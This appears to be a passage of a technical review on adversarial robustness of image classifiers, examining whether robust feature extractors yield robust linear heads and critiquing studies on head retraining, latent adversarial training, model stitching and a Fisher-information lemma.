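Carletti and colleagues call the loss of robustness drastic. That description fits CIFAR-10 at large budgets, but the ImageNet ResNet-50 at ε = 3 kept almost nine tenths of its robust accuracy. At ε = 3, all three ImageNet networks lost about four points of robust accuracy, whatever their size, but the gain in natural accuracy shrank from 1.95 points for the ResNet-18 to 0.58 for the wide network.

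Three of the nineteen networks don't fit the pattern. On CIFAR-100, the new head improved both accuracies at ε = 0.5 and lowered both at ε = 1. Both accuracies also fell slightly for the wide ImageNet network at ε = 0.5. All three are at small budgets, where the changes are around a point or less.

### How one set of features supports different accuracies

Each pair of classifiers shares an extractor, so any difference between them must come from the head. The score gap between the right class $i$ and a rival class $j$ is

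$$(w_i - w_j)^\top z + b_i - b_j$$

If an attack on the image moves the latent features by $\Delta z$, the gap changes by $(w_i - w_j)^\top \Delta z$. The change therefore depends on how far the features move and on whether they move in a direction that the head uses. A head is robust if it separates the classes along directions in which the attacker can move the features only slightly, so one head may be robust while another on the same features is not.

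The latent space is mixed in this sense. It has no single robust accuracy, because each head on it has its own natural and robust accuracies. The two-neuron example was an extreme case, and the networks in the tables show a milder version.

But the accuracies alone don't prove that the new head found extra features. Suppose the latent space were a single number on which dogs usually score higher than cats, with some overlap. Suppose also that an attacker could lower a dog's score but not raise a cat's. A head trained on attacked images would set a low threshold so that it still recognised attacked dogs, but it would mislabel some natural images of cats. A head trained on natural images would set a higher threshold. Switching from the first head to the second would raise natural accuracy and lower robust accuracy, even though both use the same feature.

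Real networks could combine both effects. To separate them, Carletti and colleagues would have needed to compare the weights of the old and new heads, or measure how far an attacker can move the features in each direction, but they reported only accuracies. The new head is less robust either way, so the distinction makes no practical difference to someone who wants to reuse the network. It does matter for the claim that the extractor holds predictive information that the original head leaves unused.

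At ε = 3, the wide ImageNet network lost four points of robust accuracy and gained about half a point of natural accuracy, which suggests that a head can also become more fragile without gaining much. Fragile directions may be barely more useful than robust ones in that network, but natural training does not penalize the head for using them.

### How strong the evidence is

Carletti and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, but this probably doesn't change the direction of the result. Heads trained on natural images tend to be more confident than heads trained on attacked images, and extreme confidence can make PGD fail, as it did with Shafahi and colleagues' deep heads. A stronger attack might therefore lower the new heads' robust accuracy more than the original heads'.

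The step size is a bigger concern at small budgets. PGD used a step size of 1 in every test, twice the budget when ε = 0.5. Each step then overshoots the permitted region and the projection pulls it back to the edge, so the search is coarse. Differences of about one point at that budget are therefore weak evidence either way.

They also did not report how much the results vary between training runs. Singh and colleagues did so for similar ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and found spreads of up to 0.44 points over five runs. Variation of that size could easily explain the exceptions at small budgets, but not the drops of four to fourteen points. Robust accuracy also fell in 18 of the 19 networks, which would be very unlikely if retraining the head had no effect.

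The largest effects come from networks that few people would use. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 budget of 3 lets the attacker change every colour value by about 14 levels out of 255, and the original classifier mislabels four in ten natural images. At the usual budget of 0.5, the loss was only 1.14 points. The ImageNet results are better evidence, because images scaled to 224 by 224 have 49 times as many pixels, so a budget of 3 spread evenly changes each value by only about two levels. All three networks still lost about four points.

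Carletti and colleagues included no ℓ∞ networks in this experiment, although they used them elsewhere in the same paper. Shafahi and colleagues, who found no loss, used only ℓ∞ networks when they retrained heads on the original task. The two experiments therefore don't give conflicting results for any one network.

The experiment also lacked a control for retraining itself. A second new head, trained for the same 15 epochs on attacked images, would have shown whether the original robustness could be recovered. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* reports the closest comparison. On CIFAR-10, a head trained on clean images, using adversarially trained features, had 84.7% natural accuracy and 42.9% robust accuracy under PGD. An adversarially trained head had 5.5 points higher robust accuracy. With features from adversarial contrastive training, which learns by comparing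 images instead of predicting labels, the difference was 6.9 points.

These gaps are about as large as the one Carletti and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, but *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* concludes more optimistically that clean training of the head sacrifices little. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a head that keeps 43 of 48 points of robustness has inherited most of it, but the five-point loss shows that the features don't guarantee the rest.

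Yu, Gao and Xu, in *LAFEAT*, likewise found that the latent features of certain supposedly robust models are surprisingly easy to attack. Carletti, Sinigaglia and colleagues (2024), in *On the limitations of adversarial training for robust image classification*, concluded that robust convolutional networks use their capacity inefficiently, which would be consistent with a head that ignores predictive features. It is unclear why the extractor would compute features that the head ignores, though the 2022 paper suggests they may be left over from early training, when the attack is still weak.

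### Sorting latent directions by robustness

If the latent space mixes robust and non-robust features, it might be possible to order them by robustness. Carletti and colleagues suggested a network that does this, much as principal component analysis (PCA) orders directions by how much the data vary along them. One network could then serve tasks that need different levels of robustness, with each head using as many of the ordered features as its task's robustness requirement allows.

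Singh and colleagues built something close to this for networks that are already trained. Their method, Robust Feature Inference, changes only the last layer. They pass the training images through the extractor and compute the matrix $\Sigma$, the average of $zz^\top$, which describes how the latent features vary together. Its eigenvectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are perpendicular directions in latent space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the features vary along $u_i$. For each class $c$, with head weights $w_c$, a direction gets the score

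$$s_c(u_i) = \lambda_i \left(w_c^\top u_i\right)^2$$

They keep the $K$ best directions for each class, pool them, and remove the part of the head's weights that lies in any other direction. The new classifier takes no longer to run than the old one.

The score has no term for an attack, which is odd for a measure of robustness. It comes from a lower bound on how well a feature still matches the label under attack. For a projection $P$ onto some set of directions, the bound is

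$$w_c^\top \Sigma P w_c \;-\; L\Delta\, \|w_c\| \sqrt{\sigma^2 + w_c^\top \Sigma w_c}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the attacker's ℓ2 budget, $L$ bounds how far the latent features can move per unit of change in the image, and $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise in the labels. The first term is the feature's usefulness on natural images, and the second is the most an attacker can subtract from it. Since the second term is the same for every projection, the best projection uses the most useful set of directions. Singh and colleagues present this as its own result, that the most robust features are also the most informative.

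The result depends on the assumption that every latent direction is equally easy to attack. If an attacker can move the features by the same distance in any direction, directions with large natural variation are safer, because the same shift matters less there. The two-neuron example meets this condition well enough. The eigenvectors are close to the sum and the difference of the neurons, and for the fragile head their scores are about 0.0067 and 0.0033. Keeping only the better direction makes the fragile head right on 90% of images, with or without an attack. But if the fragile signal $t$ took the values 3 and −3 instead of 0.1 and −0.1, and the attacker could still reverse it, the same ranking would keep the fragile signal.

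The method helps a little on real networks. Singh and colleagues tested ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with $K = 10$, using 40 PGD steps for the ℓ∞ attack and 100 for the ℓ2 attack. Interpolated adversarial training and TRADES are variants of adversarial training.

| Training of the network | Natural accuracy: before → after | Robust, ℓ∞ 8/255: before → after | Robust, ℓ2 0.5: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
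| Ordinary | 95.28% → 88.53% | 1.02% → 4.35% | 0.39% → 9.73% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.53% → 83.22% | 42.20% → 43.29% | 54.61% → 55.03% |
| Interpolated adversarial | 91.86% → 91.26% | 44.76% → 46.95% | 62.53% → 64.31% |
| TRADES | 81.22% → 80.68% | 51.93% → 53.50% | 59.87% → 61.27% |

Removing the low-scoring directions lowered the ordinary network's natural accuracy by almost seven points, but lowered that of the robust networks by less than one. So the original heads of the robust networks barely depended on those directions. The mixed view predicts this, but it would also be true if the directions held nothing useful. Applying the method to heads retrained on natural images would be more informative, because the mixed view predicts a much larger gain in robustness for those heads. Singh and colleagues applied it only to the heads that came with the networks.

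Some of the gains are smaller than they look. For a larger robust network from RobustBench, Singh and colleagues report that AutoAttack accuracy rose from 59.53% to 60.72%. But they also report 60.21% under FAB alone, and accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than that because AutoAttack includes FAB. With the lower figure, the gain is 0.68 points. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 0.21 points with $K$ set to the number of classes, and 0.83 points with the best $K$ they found.

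PGD also overestimated the robustness of some of the original networks. A ResNet-18 trained with the Carlini and Wagner loss had 40.01% robust accuracy on images perturbed to fool it, but only 3.92% on images perturbed to fool its modified version. Its true robust accuracy was evidently below 40.01%, so the improvement measured from that figure means little.

The choice of $K$ works like the control that Carletti and colleagues imagined, but over a small range. In the PGD-trained network, it raises ℓ∞ robustness by 1.1 points and lowers natural accuracy by 0.3 points. The ranking also failed one layer further down, where the same procedure reduced that network's robust accuracy from 42.20% to 36.06%. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applies a related idea outside the latent space, using sparse PCA learned from the data to discard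 directions an attacker could exploit.

### Ranking single neurons

Other methods rank neurons instead of directions. *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes one called latent masking. It compares each neuron's activation before the last layer with and without an attack, and treats the neurons that change least as robust. Unlike Singh and colleagues' score, this measures the effect of an attack directly, but it can miss robustness that only appears when neurons are combined. Suppose two neurons output $r + t$ and $r - t$, and an attacker reverses $t$. Both outputs change by the same amount in opposite directions, so the ranking can't distinguish the neurons, even though their sum, $2r$, is perfectly robust and their difference, $2t$, is perfectly fragile.

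Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, ranked neurons by their importance to each class. In one version, they switched off each neuron in turn and measured how far the class score fell. In five robust CIFAR-10 networks, successful attacks on average reduced the activations of neurons important to the right class by 33% and raised those of neurons important to the wrong class by 33%. The activations of neurons important to no class barely changed.

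Their defence runs the network once on a slightly noisy copy of the image to get a provisional label, then again using only the neurons that matter most to that label. They tested it on a Wide-ResNet with 640 neurons before the last layer, keeping 50 per class. Their strictest measure counts an image as robust only if it survives nine attacks, including some designed for the undefended network.

| Version | AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks |
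|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| Noise only | 56.19% | 56.14% |
| 50 random neurons, with noise | 56.20% | 56.15% |
| 50 important neurons, no noise | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| 50 important neurons, with noise | 59.61% | 57.88% |

Without noise, the attacker can reuse images that fool the original network. The provisional label is then wrong, so the second run keeps the wrong neurons and the gain disappears. The 1.76-point gain that remains with noise depends on both parts of the defence, so it is weak evidence that the discarded neurons were fragile.

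Ranking individual neurons may not reveal much, because a robust network can spread information evenly across them. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) studied a ResNet-50 trained adversarially on ImageNet at an ℓ2 budget of 3, and found that random subsets of its last-layer neurons did almost as well on new tasks as the full layer. Different random subsets gave very similar results, and the robust network could lose far more neurons than an ordinary one before its accuracy dropped.

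Measuring which neurons move under attack also doesn't reliably show which ones would be safe for a new head to use. The attacks in these tests are meant to fool the original head, so they need not move neurons that head ignores. A neuron that stays still may be robust, or it may be vulnerable but unused by the original head. If it is vulnerable, an attack on a new head that relies on it might move it.

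## The view that the inner layers stay fragile

The linear head is only a network's last layer. If we cut the network lower down, several layers sit above the cut. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) tested whether these upper layers are robust to changes in the activations they receive. They attacked the activations of adversarially trained networks and found that small changes caused many errors. They concluded that the inner layers of a robust network are "still highly vulnerable", and that fixing this would make the whole network more robust.

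### Attacking the activations at each layer

Let $f$ now stand for the whole classifier, from pixels to class scores. Kumari and colleagues cut it after layer $i$ and write it as

$$f(x) = g_i(h_i(x))$$

where $h_i$ consists of the first $i$ layers and $g_i$ of all the layers above them. When $i = 0$, $g_i$ is the full network, so an attack at layer 0 is an ordinary attack on the image.

An attack at a higher layer needs its own budget, because activations have no fixed scale as pixels do. Kumari's team based this budget on how far adversarial images move the activations. They attacked the test images in the usual way, measured how far the activations at layer $i$ moved, and averaged the result:

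$$\epsilon_i \propto \operatorname{mean}_{x}\, \left\| h_i(x) - h_i(x^{adv}) \right\|_\infty$$

They then ran PGD on the activations at layer $i$, letting each one change by at most $\epsilon_i$, and measured how often $g_i$ still gave the right label.

On all five datasets, the upper sub-networks were less robust than the whole network. Robust accuracy generally fell as the cut moved deeper, then partly recovered in the last few layers. The deepest cut was just before the layer that computes the class scores.

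This budget can allow a much larger shift than an adversarial image causes, because the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change in any single activation. Suppose an adversarial image moves one of 640 activations by 1 and the others by 0.1 each. That shift has an ℓ2 length of about 2.7. With a budget of 1, an attacker inside the network can move all 640 activations by 1, a shift of length 25.3. The formula also doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, and a larger constant makes every layer look more fragile.

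### How a robust network can have fragile parts

Kumari and colleagues support their view with an argument about Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a function limits how much its output can change per unit of change in its input:

$$\|f(x+\nu) - f(x)\| \le L_f \|\nu\|$$

If $L_f$ is low, a small change to the image can't change the class scores much. For a network cut into two parts, the constants of the parts give an upper bound on the constant of the whole:

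$$L_f \le L_g \cdot L_h$$

So if both parts have low constants, the whole network does too. This is a good reason to expect a more robust upper part to help. But as Kumari's team point out, a robust network can still have a very fragile upper part.

For example, suppose the input is a pair of numbers. The lower part $h$ keeps the first number and replaces the second with 0, and the upper part computes $g(z_1, z_2) = z_1 + 1000 z_2$. The whole network outputs the first number, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The constant of $g$ is about 1,000, but $g$ is fragile only to changes in $z_2$, which is 0 for every input.

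The activation attack would still indicate a serious weakness here. If an attacker can change each input number by 0.01, the first activation can move by 0.01, and that becomes the limit for both activations. An attacker who changes the activations directly can then shift the output by about 10, while one who changes the input can shift it by only 0.01.

Kumari's team also estimated Lipschitz constants by adding noise to inputs and activations and measuring how much the output changed. Adversarial training lowered the constant of the whole network, but they saw no such pattern in the sub-networks. They took this as further evidence that the inner layers are fragile. This evidence is weak, because random noise rarely points in the direction that changes the output most, and a sub-network's constant, like the displacement, depends on the scale of its activations.

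### Latent adversarial training

The remedy that Kumari and colleagues proposed did improve robustness in their tests. Latent adversarial training (LAT) starts from an adversarially trained network and trains it for a few more epochs, attacking both the image and one inner layer $m$. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run PGD on a batch of training images and compute the loss on the attacked images, $J_{adv}$.
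2. Pass the natural images through the first $m$ layers, and set the budget at layer $m$ from how far the attacked images moved the activations there.
3. Run PGD on the activations within that budget, and compute the loss of the upper layers on the result, $J_{latent}$.
4. Update the weights to reduce $\omega J_{adv} + (1-\omega) J_{latent}$.

On CIFAR-10 the best value of $\omega$ was 0.2, which in this formula gives the latent loss four fifths of the weight.

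For comparison, they gave the same networks an equal number of extra epochs of ordinary adversarial training. The standard attack used 10 PGD steps on the CIFAR datasets and SVHN, 8 on Restricted ImageNet and 40 on MNIST. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broader classes.

| Dataset | More adversarial training: natural / PGD / PGD-100 | LAT: natural / PGD / PGD-100 |
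|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.27% / 47.12% / 46.19% | 87.80% / 53.84% / 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.38% / 22.72% / 22.21% | 60.94% / 27.03% / 26.41% |
| SVHN | 91.88% / 54.58% / 53.52% | 91.65% / 60.23% / 59.97% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 91.83% / 17.52% / 16.04% | 89.86% / 22.00% / 20.11% |
| MNIST | 98.40% / 93.75% / 92.92% | 98.38% / 94.21% / 93.31% |

On CIFAR-10, two epochs of LAT raised robust accuracy by 6.7 points and natural accuracy by half a point. Gaussian noise at the inner layer, used in place of the activation attack, did not help and gave a robust accuracy of 46.99%. A one-step activation attack gave only 48.83%. The table reports the best layer for each dataset, which could overstate the gains, but choosing one of four layers at random at each step still gave 53.50% on CIFAR-10.

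The gains persisted under the stronger attacks that Kumari's team tried. Increasing the PGD steps from 10 to 100 lowered both CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy by about a point. The LAT network also did better against black-box attacks, some of which use only a network's outputs, so gradient masking is a less likely explanation. AutoAttack came out a year later, in 2020, so Kumari's team could not measure how much of the gain it would remove. AutoAttack would have to lower the LAT network's PGD-100 score by nine points to reach the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for Mądry and colleagues' network.

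### Activations that no image can produce

As in the two-neuron example, an activation attack can rely on activations that no permitted image could cause, and this is the main objection to the evidence from Kumari's team. The activations that an image attacker can reach at layer $i$ form the set

$$R_i(x) = \{\, h_i(x+\delta) : \delta \in \Delta(x) \,\}$$

Attacking the image is the same as attacking $g_i$ while staying inside $R_i(x)$. The robust accuracy of the whole network therefore equals the robust accuracy of $g_i$ on the activations an image attacker can produce. The activation attack replaces $R_i(x)$ with a box around $h_i(x)$.

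If the box contains all of $R_i(x)$, the upper sub-network can't be more robust on the box than the whole network is on images. A large enough budget will therefore make the upper layers look at least as fragile as the whole network, however well it was trained. Kumari and colleagues used an average as their budget, so for some images the box won't contain all of $R_i(x)$. Even so, a gap in robustness is much less surprising than it first seems.

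The box also has far more dimensions than an attacker can use by changing the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while the first stage of a Wide-ResNet ten times the basic width outputs 160 maps of 32 by 32, or 163,840 activations. Changes to the image can reach at most a 3,072-dimensional surface in that space. Robustness partly recovers just before the class scores, possibly because there are only 640 activations there and because only a linear layer remains above the cut.

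The Latent Attack developed by Kumari's team provides a useful test of the objection. It first finds a damaging change to the activations, then looks for a permitted change to the image that reproduces it, and repeats the two steps. If images could produce the damaging activations, this attack should clearly beat PGD. On CIFAR-10 it left 47.46% robust accuracy, compared with 47.41% for PGD-10. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 22.87% and 23.01%. The difference was noticeable only on MNIST, with 90.78% for the Latent Attack and 92.52% for PGD-100.

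The attack also worked best from the first or second layer tested, close to the pixels, although the sub-networks further up were generally more fragile. This suggests that an attacker who can change only the image can't cause most of the damage possible deeper in the network. But the attack may have missed images that would cause it, because finding an image that reproduces a given set of deep activations is a hard optimisation problem. AutoAttack doesn't depend on matching activations, however, and it found only slightly more errors than PGD-20 in Mądry and colleagues' network.

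If image attackers can't reach most of these activations, LAT plausibly helps because upper layers trained to tolerate a whole box of changes also tolerate, with some margin, the smaller set that images can cause. The improvement would then show that the upper layers had room to become more robust, but not that attackers had been exploiting the unreachable activations.

### Stitching robust and standard networks together

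Model stitching tests the inner layers without this problem, because the attacker still changes only the image. In *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, Balogh and Jelasity (2023) joined the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another with a small connecting layer. They froze both networks' layers and trained only the connecting layer, which applies the same affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) to the channels at every position of the activation map. Halfway up a ResNet-18, where there are 128 channels, the connecting layer has only 16,512 trainable parameters.

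Balogh and Jelasity's main experiments used ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with a possible join after each of eight blocks. One robust network had 84.59% natural and 56.66% robust accuracy, and another had 80.24% and 52.07%. The standard networks had natural accuracies of 90.67% and 93.66% and no robust accuracy. They measured robustness with a faster version of AutoAttack, which gave robust accuracies 0.7 to 3.8 points higher than the full version on five robust networks.

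With the connecting layer trained on natural images, the stitched networks kept their natural accuracy wherever the join was, but their robust accuracy depended heavily on the join's position. The last column of the table shows the results of training the layer on attacked images as well.

| Lower layers | Upper layers | Robust accuracy, joined on natural images | Robust accuracy, joined with attacked images |
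|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | Lost in the first half, kept near the output | Kept at every layer |
| Standard | Robust | Gone after the first few blocks | Partly kept in the first few blocks, then gone |
| Robust | Standard | Kept only near the output | Kept only near the output |

The last row doesn't fit well with the view that fragile upper layers limit a network's robustness. The final blocks of a standard network, which had not been trained to resist attacks, worked well on top of robust lower layers. Robustness near the output seems to depend mostly on the features coming from the lower layers.

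In the middle layers, however, Balogh and Jelasity found evidence of fragility by stitching a robust network to itself. The connecting layer could have learned the identity map and left the network unchanged. When trained on natural images, it instead raised natural accuracy at almost every layer, and robust accuracy could fall sharply. So the middle activations of a robust network do contain predictive information that an attacker can reverse by perturbing the image, and a small affine map is enough to expose it. This is better evidence of fragility inside the network than an activation attack gives. It also fits the collapse that Shafahi and colleagues saw when they retrained several blocks on natural images, although they retrained many more parameters.

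Balogh and Jelasity find that robust and standard networks differ most in the middle layers, after the early layers have processed the image but before the activations form clear clusters by class. They suggest that the last layers are interchangeable because this clustering happens in both kinds of network. To support this, they replaced the last layers of a CIFAR-10 network with those of a network trained on house numbers, and the combined network could still classify CIFAR-10 images. The clustering explanation is speculative, but the stitching patterns were similar in three other convolutional architectures and on other small-image datasets.

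### Measuring similarity layer by layer

Another way to compare networks is to measure how similarly they arrange the same images. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this for two sets of activations, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per image and each column shifted to mean zero:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two sets differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

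Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) found very little similarity between robust and standard networks of the same design in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*. Even distant layers within a robust network resembled each other, while standard networks had distinct groups of similar layers.

Cianfarani and colleagues also compared each network's activations on natural and attacked images. In standard networks, the two sets of activations stayed very similar through as much as the first third of the layers, then diverged until their similarity was almost zero at the output. In robust networks, they stayed similar until roughly the last ten layers, which is a short stretch because every convolution, normalisation, activation and pooling step counts as a layer.

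The later layers were also where robust networks overfitted. A robust Wide-ResNet had 98.2% robust accuracy on its training images but 44.2% on test images. Its first two groups of blocks were close to their final state after ten epochs, while the later layers kept changing substantially as the loss on attacked validation images rose.

High CKA doesn't guarantee that image attacks leave the middle of a robust network almost untouched, although these results seem to suggest that they do. In the two-neuron example, the attack makes the fragile head wrong on every image, yet the CKA between the natural and attacked activations is 0.996 because the large signal $r$ dominates the measure.

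Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, address this weakness by comparing how sensitive networks are to small changes in the input. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the input, a small step of size $\epsilon$ in direction $v$ moves the activations by a squared distance of about

$$\epsilon^2\, v^\top J(x)^\top J(x)\, v$$

Averaging $J^\top J$ over many images shows which changes a layer responds to most. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani used this average to find smooth image deformations that affect one group of networks more than another, then tested the deformations on new images and new networks.

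They compared ResNet-18s at the layer before the class scores. On their measure of separation, standard networks differed from PGD-trained ones by 0.99 and from TRADES-trained ones by 1.22, while the two robust groups differed from each other by only 0.28. Standard and robust networks therefore respond to different things at this depth, even though stitching makes them look interchangeable there. But the comparison used smooth deformations rather than pixel attacks, so it doesn't measure adversarial robustness.

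### Do robust networks converge on one representation?

If all robust networks learned much the same features, findings about the inner layers of one would apply to the rest. Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that they do learn much the same features, after finding that robust ImageNet networks with different architectures had very similar representations. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and three datasets, using the activations before the last layer.

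On ImageNet, similarity rose with the training budget on all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks correlated significantly with robustness. Similarity was high overall on the ImageNet subset but not on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks' natural accuracies ranged from 57.48% to 86.14% at the largest budget, and this variation in quality may have made them less similar.

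As robustness increased, the networks' features became more similar, but the networks agreed less often on the labels of natural images. Klabunde and colleagues could not attribute this disagreement to differences in the features. On ImageNet, three of the four measures showed more similar features for images that two networks labelled differently than for images they labelled the same. On the nearest-neighbour measure, the difference was less than one neighbour in ten.

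They then replaced the heads of the most robust ImageNet networks with new linear heads trained on natural images. The new heads generally agreed with one another more than the original heads or the heads of standard networks did. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the original heads rather than the features beneath them. The new heads were less accurate on natural images and lost some robustness. Carletti and colleagues' new heads also lost robustness, but they gained natural accuracy on what appear to be some of the same public networks, so the details of head training probably matter.

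## Does a robust representation guarantee a robust classifier on top of it?

New heads on robust extractors kept their robustness in some experiments and lost much of it in others. Several teams have published theorems on whether such losses are avoidable. A margin protects a linear head if it is larger than the change an attacker can make to the head's score, but neither a robust extractor nor natural training of the head ensures a margin that large. The most optimistic conclusion, that every classifier built on robust features must be robust, comes from a 2021 paper. It doesn't follow from the lemma the paper bases it on, although the lemma is true.

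### A lemma about Fisher information

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, compared how sensitive a network's latent features and its class scores are to the image. Their measure is Fisher information, which captures how much the distribution of a noisy quantity shifts when something it depends on changes slightly. For latent features $z$ with distribution $p(z|x)$ given the image $x$, it is the matrix

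$$F_{z|x} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z|x)}\left[\nabla_x \log p(z|x)\; \nabla_x \log p(z|x)^\top\right]$$

with one row and one column for every pixel value. The trace of this matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) is the total sensitivity to all the pixel values. A trained network computes the same features every time it processes the same image, so the definition needs a source of noise, which Terzi and colleagues take from the randomness of training.

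Their Lemma 5.1 concerns a linear head $y = Az + b$ with fewer outputs than latent features:

$$\operatorname{tr} F_{y|x} \le \operatorname{tr} F_{z|x}$$

The proof relies on the data processing inequality, the principle that processing a signal can't add information about its source. The head receives only $z$, so its output can't contain more information about the image than $z$ does. An earlier theorem extends the principle to Fisher information. Terzi's team conclude that all models that use robust features "have to be robust".

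The lemma is easy to check with a simple kind of noise. Suppose every latent feature carries independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the latent features with respect to the pixels. For a single image,

$$F_{z|x} = \frac{J^\top J}{\sigma^2}, \qquad F_{y|x} = \frac{J^\top P J}{\sigma^2}$$

where $P$ projects the latent space onto the directions that the head uses. The head discards all other directions, so the trace can only fall or stay the same. The size of the head's weights makes no difference. Multiplying $A$ by 1,000 amplifies the signal and the noise equally, which leaves the Fisher information unchanged.

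### Why the lemma doesn't make a new head robust

The lemma compares sensitivity with noise, but an attack changes the label when it closes the gap between two class scores. An example from the same paper shows that the trace can fall sharply without the classifier becoming more robust. For a two-class model that gives the first class the probability $p = \text{sigmoid}(w^\top x)$, the trace is $\|w\|^2$ times the average of $p(1-p)$. An image with $w^\top x = 1$ contributes $0.197\,\|w\|^2$. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises $p$ for this image to almost 1 and reduces its contribution to $0.0045\,\|w\|^2$ (where $w$ is still the original weights), about 43 times lower. The decision boundary doesn't move, so exactly the same attacks succeed.

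Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, also argue that Fisher information is a flawed measure of robustness because it captures average sensitivity to vanishingly small changes, while an attacker picks the worst change of a finite size.

The data processing inequality alone does not guarantee that a classifier built on a robust representation is robust. Suppose the representation $z$ is just the raw pixels plus some noise. No permitted attack can move $z$ further than the budget allows, and every network's output is a processed version of $z$. The inequality therefore also applies to ordinarily trained networks, which are not robust.

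There is also a gap in the argument for the lemma's premise, that $F_{z|x}$ is small. Terzi and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes it small, but the training loss depends on the class probabilities, so it penalises the combined sensitivity of the extractor and the original head. The lemma shows that insensitive features lead to an insensitive output, and their argument would need the reverse. In a ResNet-18 with 512 latent features and ten classes, the class probabilities depend on at most nine directions in latent space, because only the differences between scores matter. An attacker could move the features along the other 503 directions without affecting the training loss. Training may limit those movements anyway, since all the directions share the same earlier layers, but this would have to be tested.

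Terzi's team studied the natural accuracy of their transferred models. For robustness, they cited Shafahi and colleagues, whose transferred models kept only part of the original robustness, and Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a new network on images built from a robust network's features. The lemma doesn't really apply to this new network, because it takes ordinary pixels as input in use, and those pixels don't have to pass through the robust features first.

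Terzi and Susto, who co-wrote the 2021 paper containing the lemma, later worked with Carletti on the experiment in which new heads usually lost robustness. Carletti and colleagues describe their results as in line with the 2021 paper, but they are referring to a different claim in it, that a robust network preserves information about the image which its own classifier can't access. That claim is hard to combine with the lemma, because if a new head can access that information and an attacker can reverse it, the new head won't be robust.

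### The margin a head needs

A useful guarantee has to include the margin. Take a two-class head that computes the score $s(x) = w^\top f(x) + b$ and chooses a class by its sign. The decision survives an attack $\delta$ if the original score is larger in size than the change that the attack makes to it:

$$|s(x)| > \left|w^\top\big(f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big)\right|$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most $\|w\|$ times the distance the features move. So the decision is certainly safe if

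$$\frac{|s(x)|}{\|w\|} > D(x)$$

where $D(x)$ is the largest displacement from the displacement test. The left-hand side is the distance from the latent features to the decision boundary. Unlike the Fisher information, this condition compares two lengths in the same space, so rescaling the features or the weights doesn't affect it.

The simpler condition can be very pessimistic because it assumes that every displacement points straight at the boundary. In 512 dimensions, a displacement in a random direction typically changes the score by about one twenty-third of what the bound allows. Real attacks aren't random, but the attack that moves the features farthest isn't necessarily the one that does the most damage to a given head.

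### Two features and three heads

Suppose a network has two latent features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and that the label and both features are each 1 or −1 on natural images. $z_1$ equals the label on 80% of these images and $z_2$ on 95%, and the two features are independent given the label. An attacker can simultaneously shift $z_1$ by up to 0.2 and $z_2$ by up to 1.5. $z_1$ is then a robust feature and $z_2$ a useful, non-robust one, by the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues. The average of $z_2$ times the label is 0.9 on natural images, but an attack can lower it to −0.6.

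A head with weights $(1, 0)$ uses only the first feature. It classifies 80% of images correctly, and the attack never changes its prediction because a shift of 0.2 can't reverse a score of 1.

A head with weights $(1, 1.3)$ always predicts the label indicated by the second feature, $z_2$, on natural images, so it is right on 95% of them. On 76% of images both features are right, and the score in favour of the right label is 2.3. The attacker can lower this score by at most $0.2 + 1.3 \times 1.5 = 2.15$, so it stays positive and the attack fails. On the 19% where only $z_2$ is right, the score is 0.3 and the attack succeeds.

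When we fit the head by logistic regression on natural data, the best weight for each feature is the natural logarithm of its odds of being right. This gives 1.39 for $z_1$ and 2.94 for $z_2$, so the head is proportional to $(1, 2.12)$. Its score is 3.12 when both features are right, but the attacker can now remove 3.38, which makes every correct prediction wrong.

| Head | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Greatest distance to boundary | Trace of Fisher information (× 1/σ²) |
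|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| (1, 1.3) | 95% | 76% | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| (1, 2.12) | 95% | 0% | 1.33 | 1.85 |

The last column assumes Gaussian noise and treats 0.2 and 1.5 as the sensitivities of the two features. The latent features themselves have a trace of 2.29, so all three heads satisfy the lemma, including the one with no robust accuracy.

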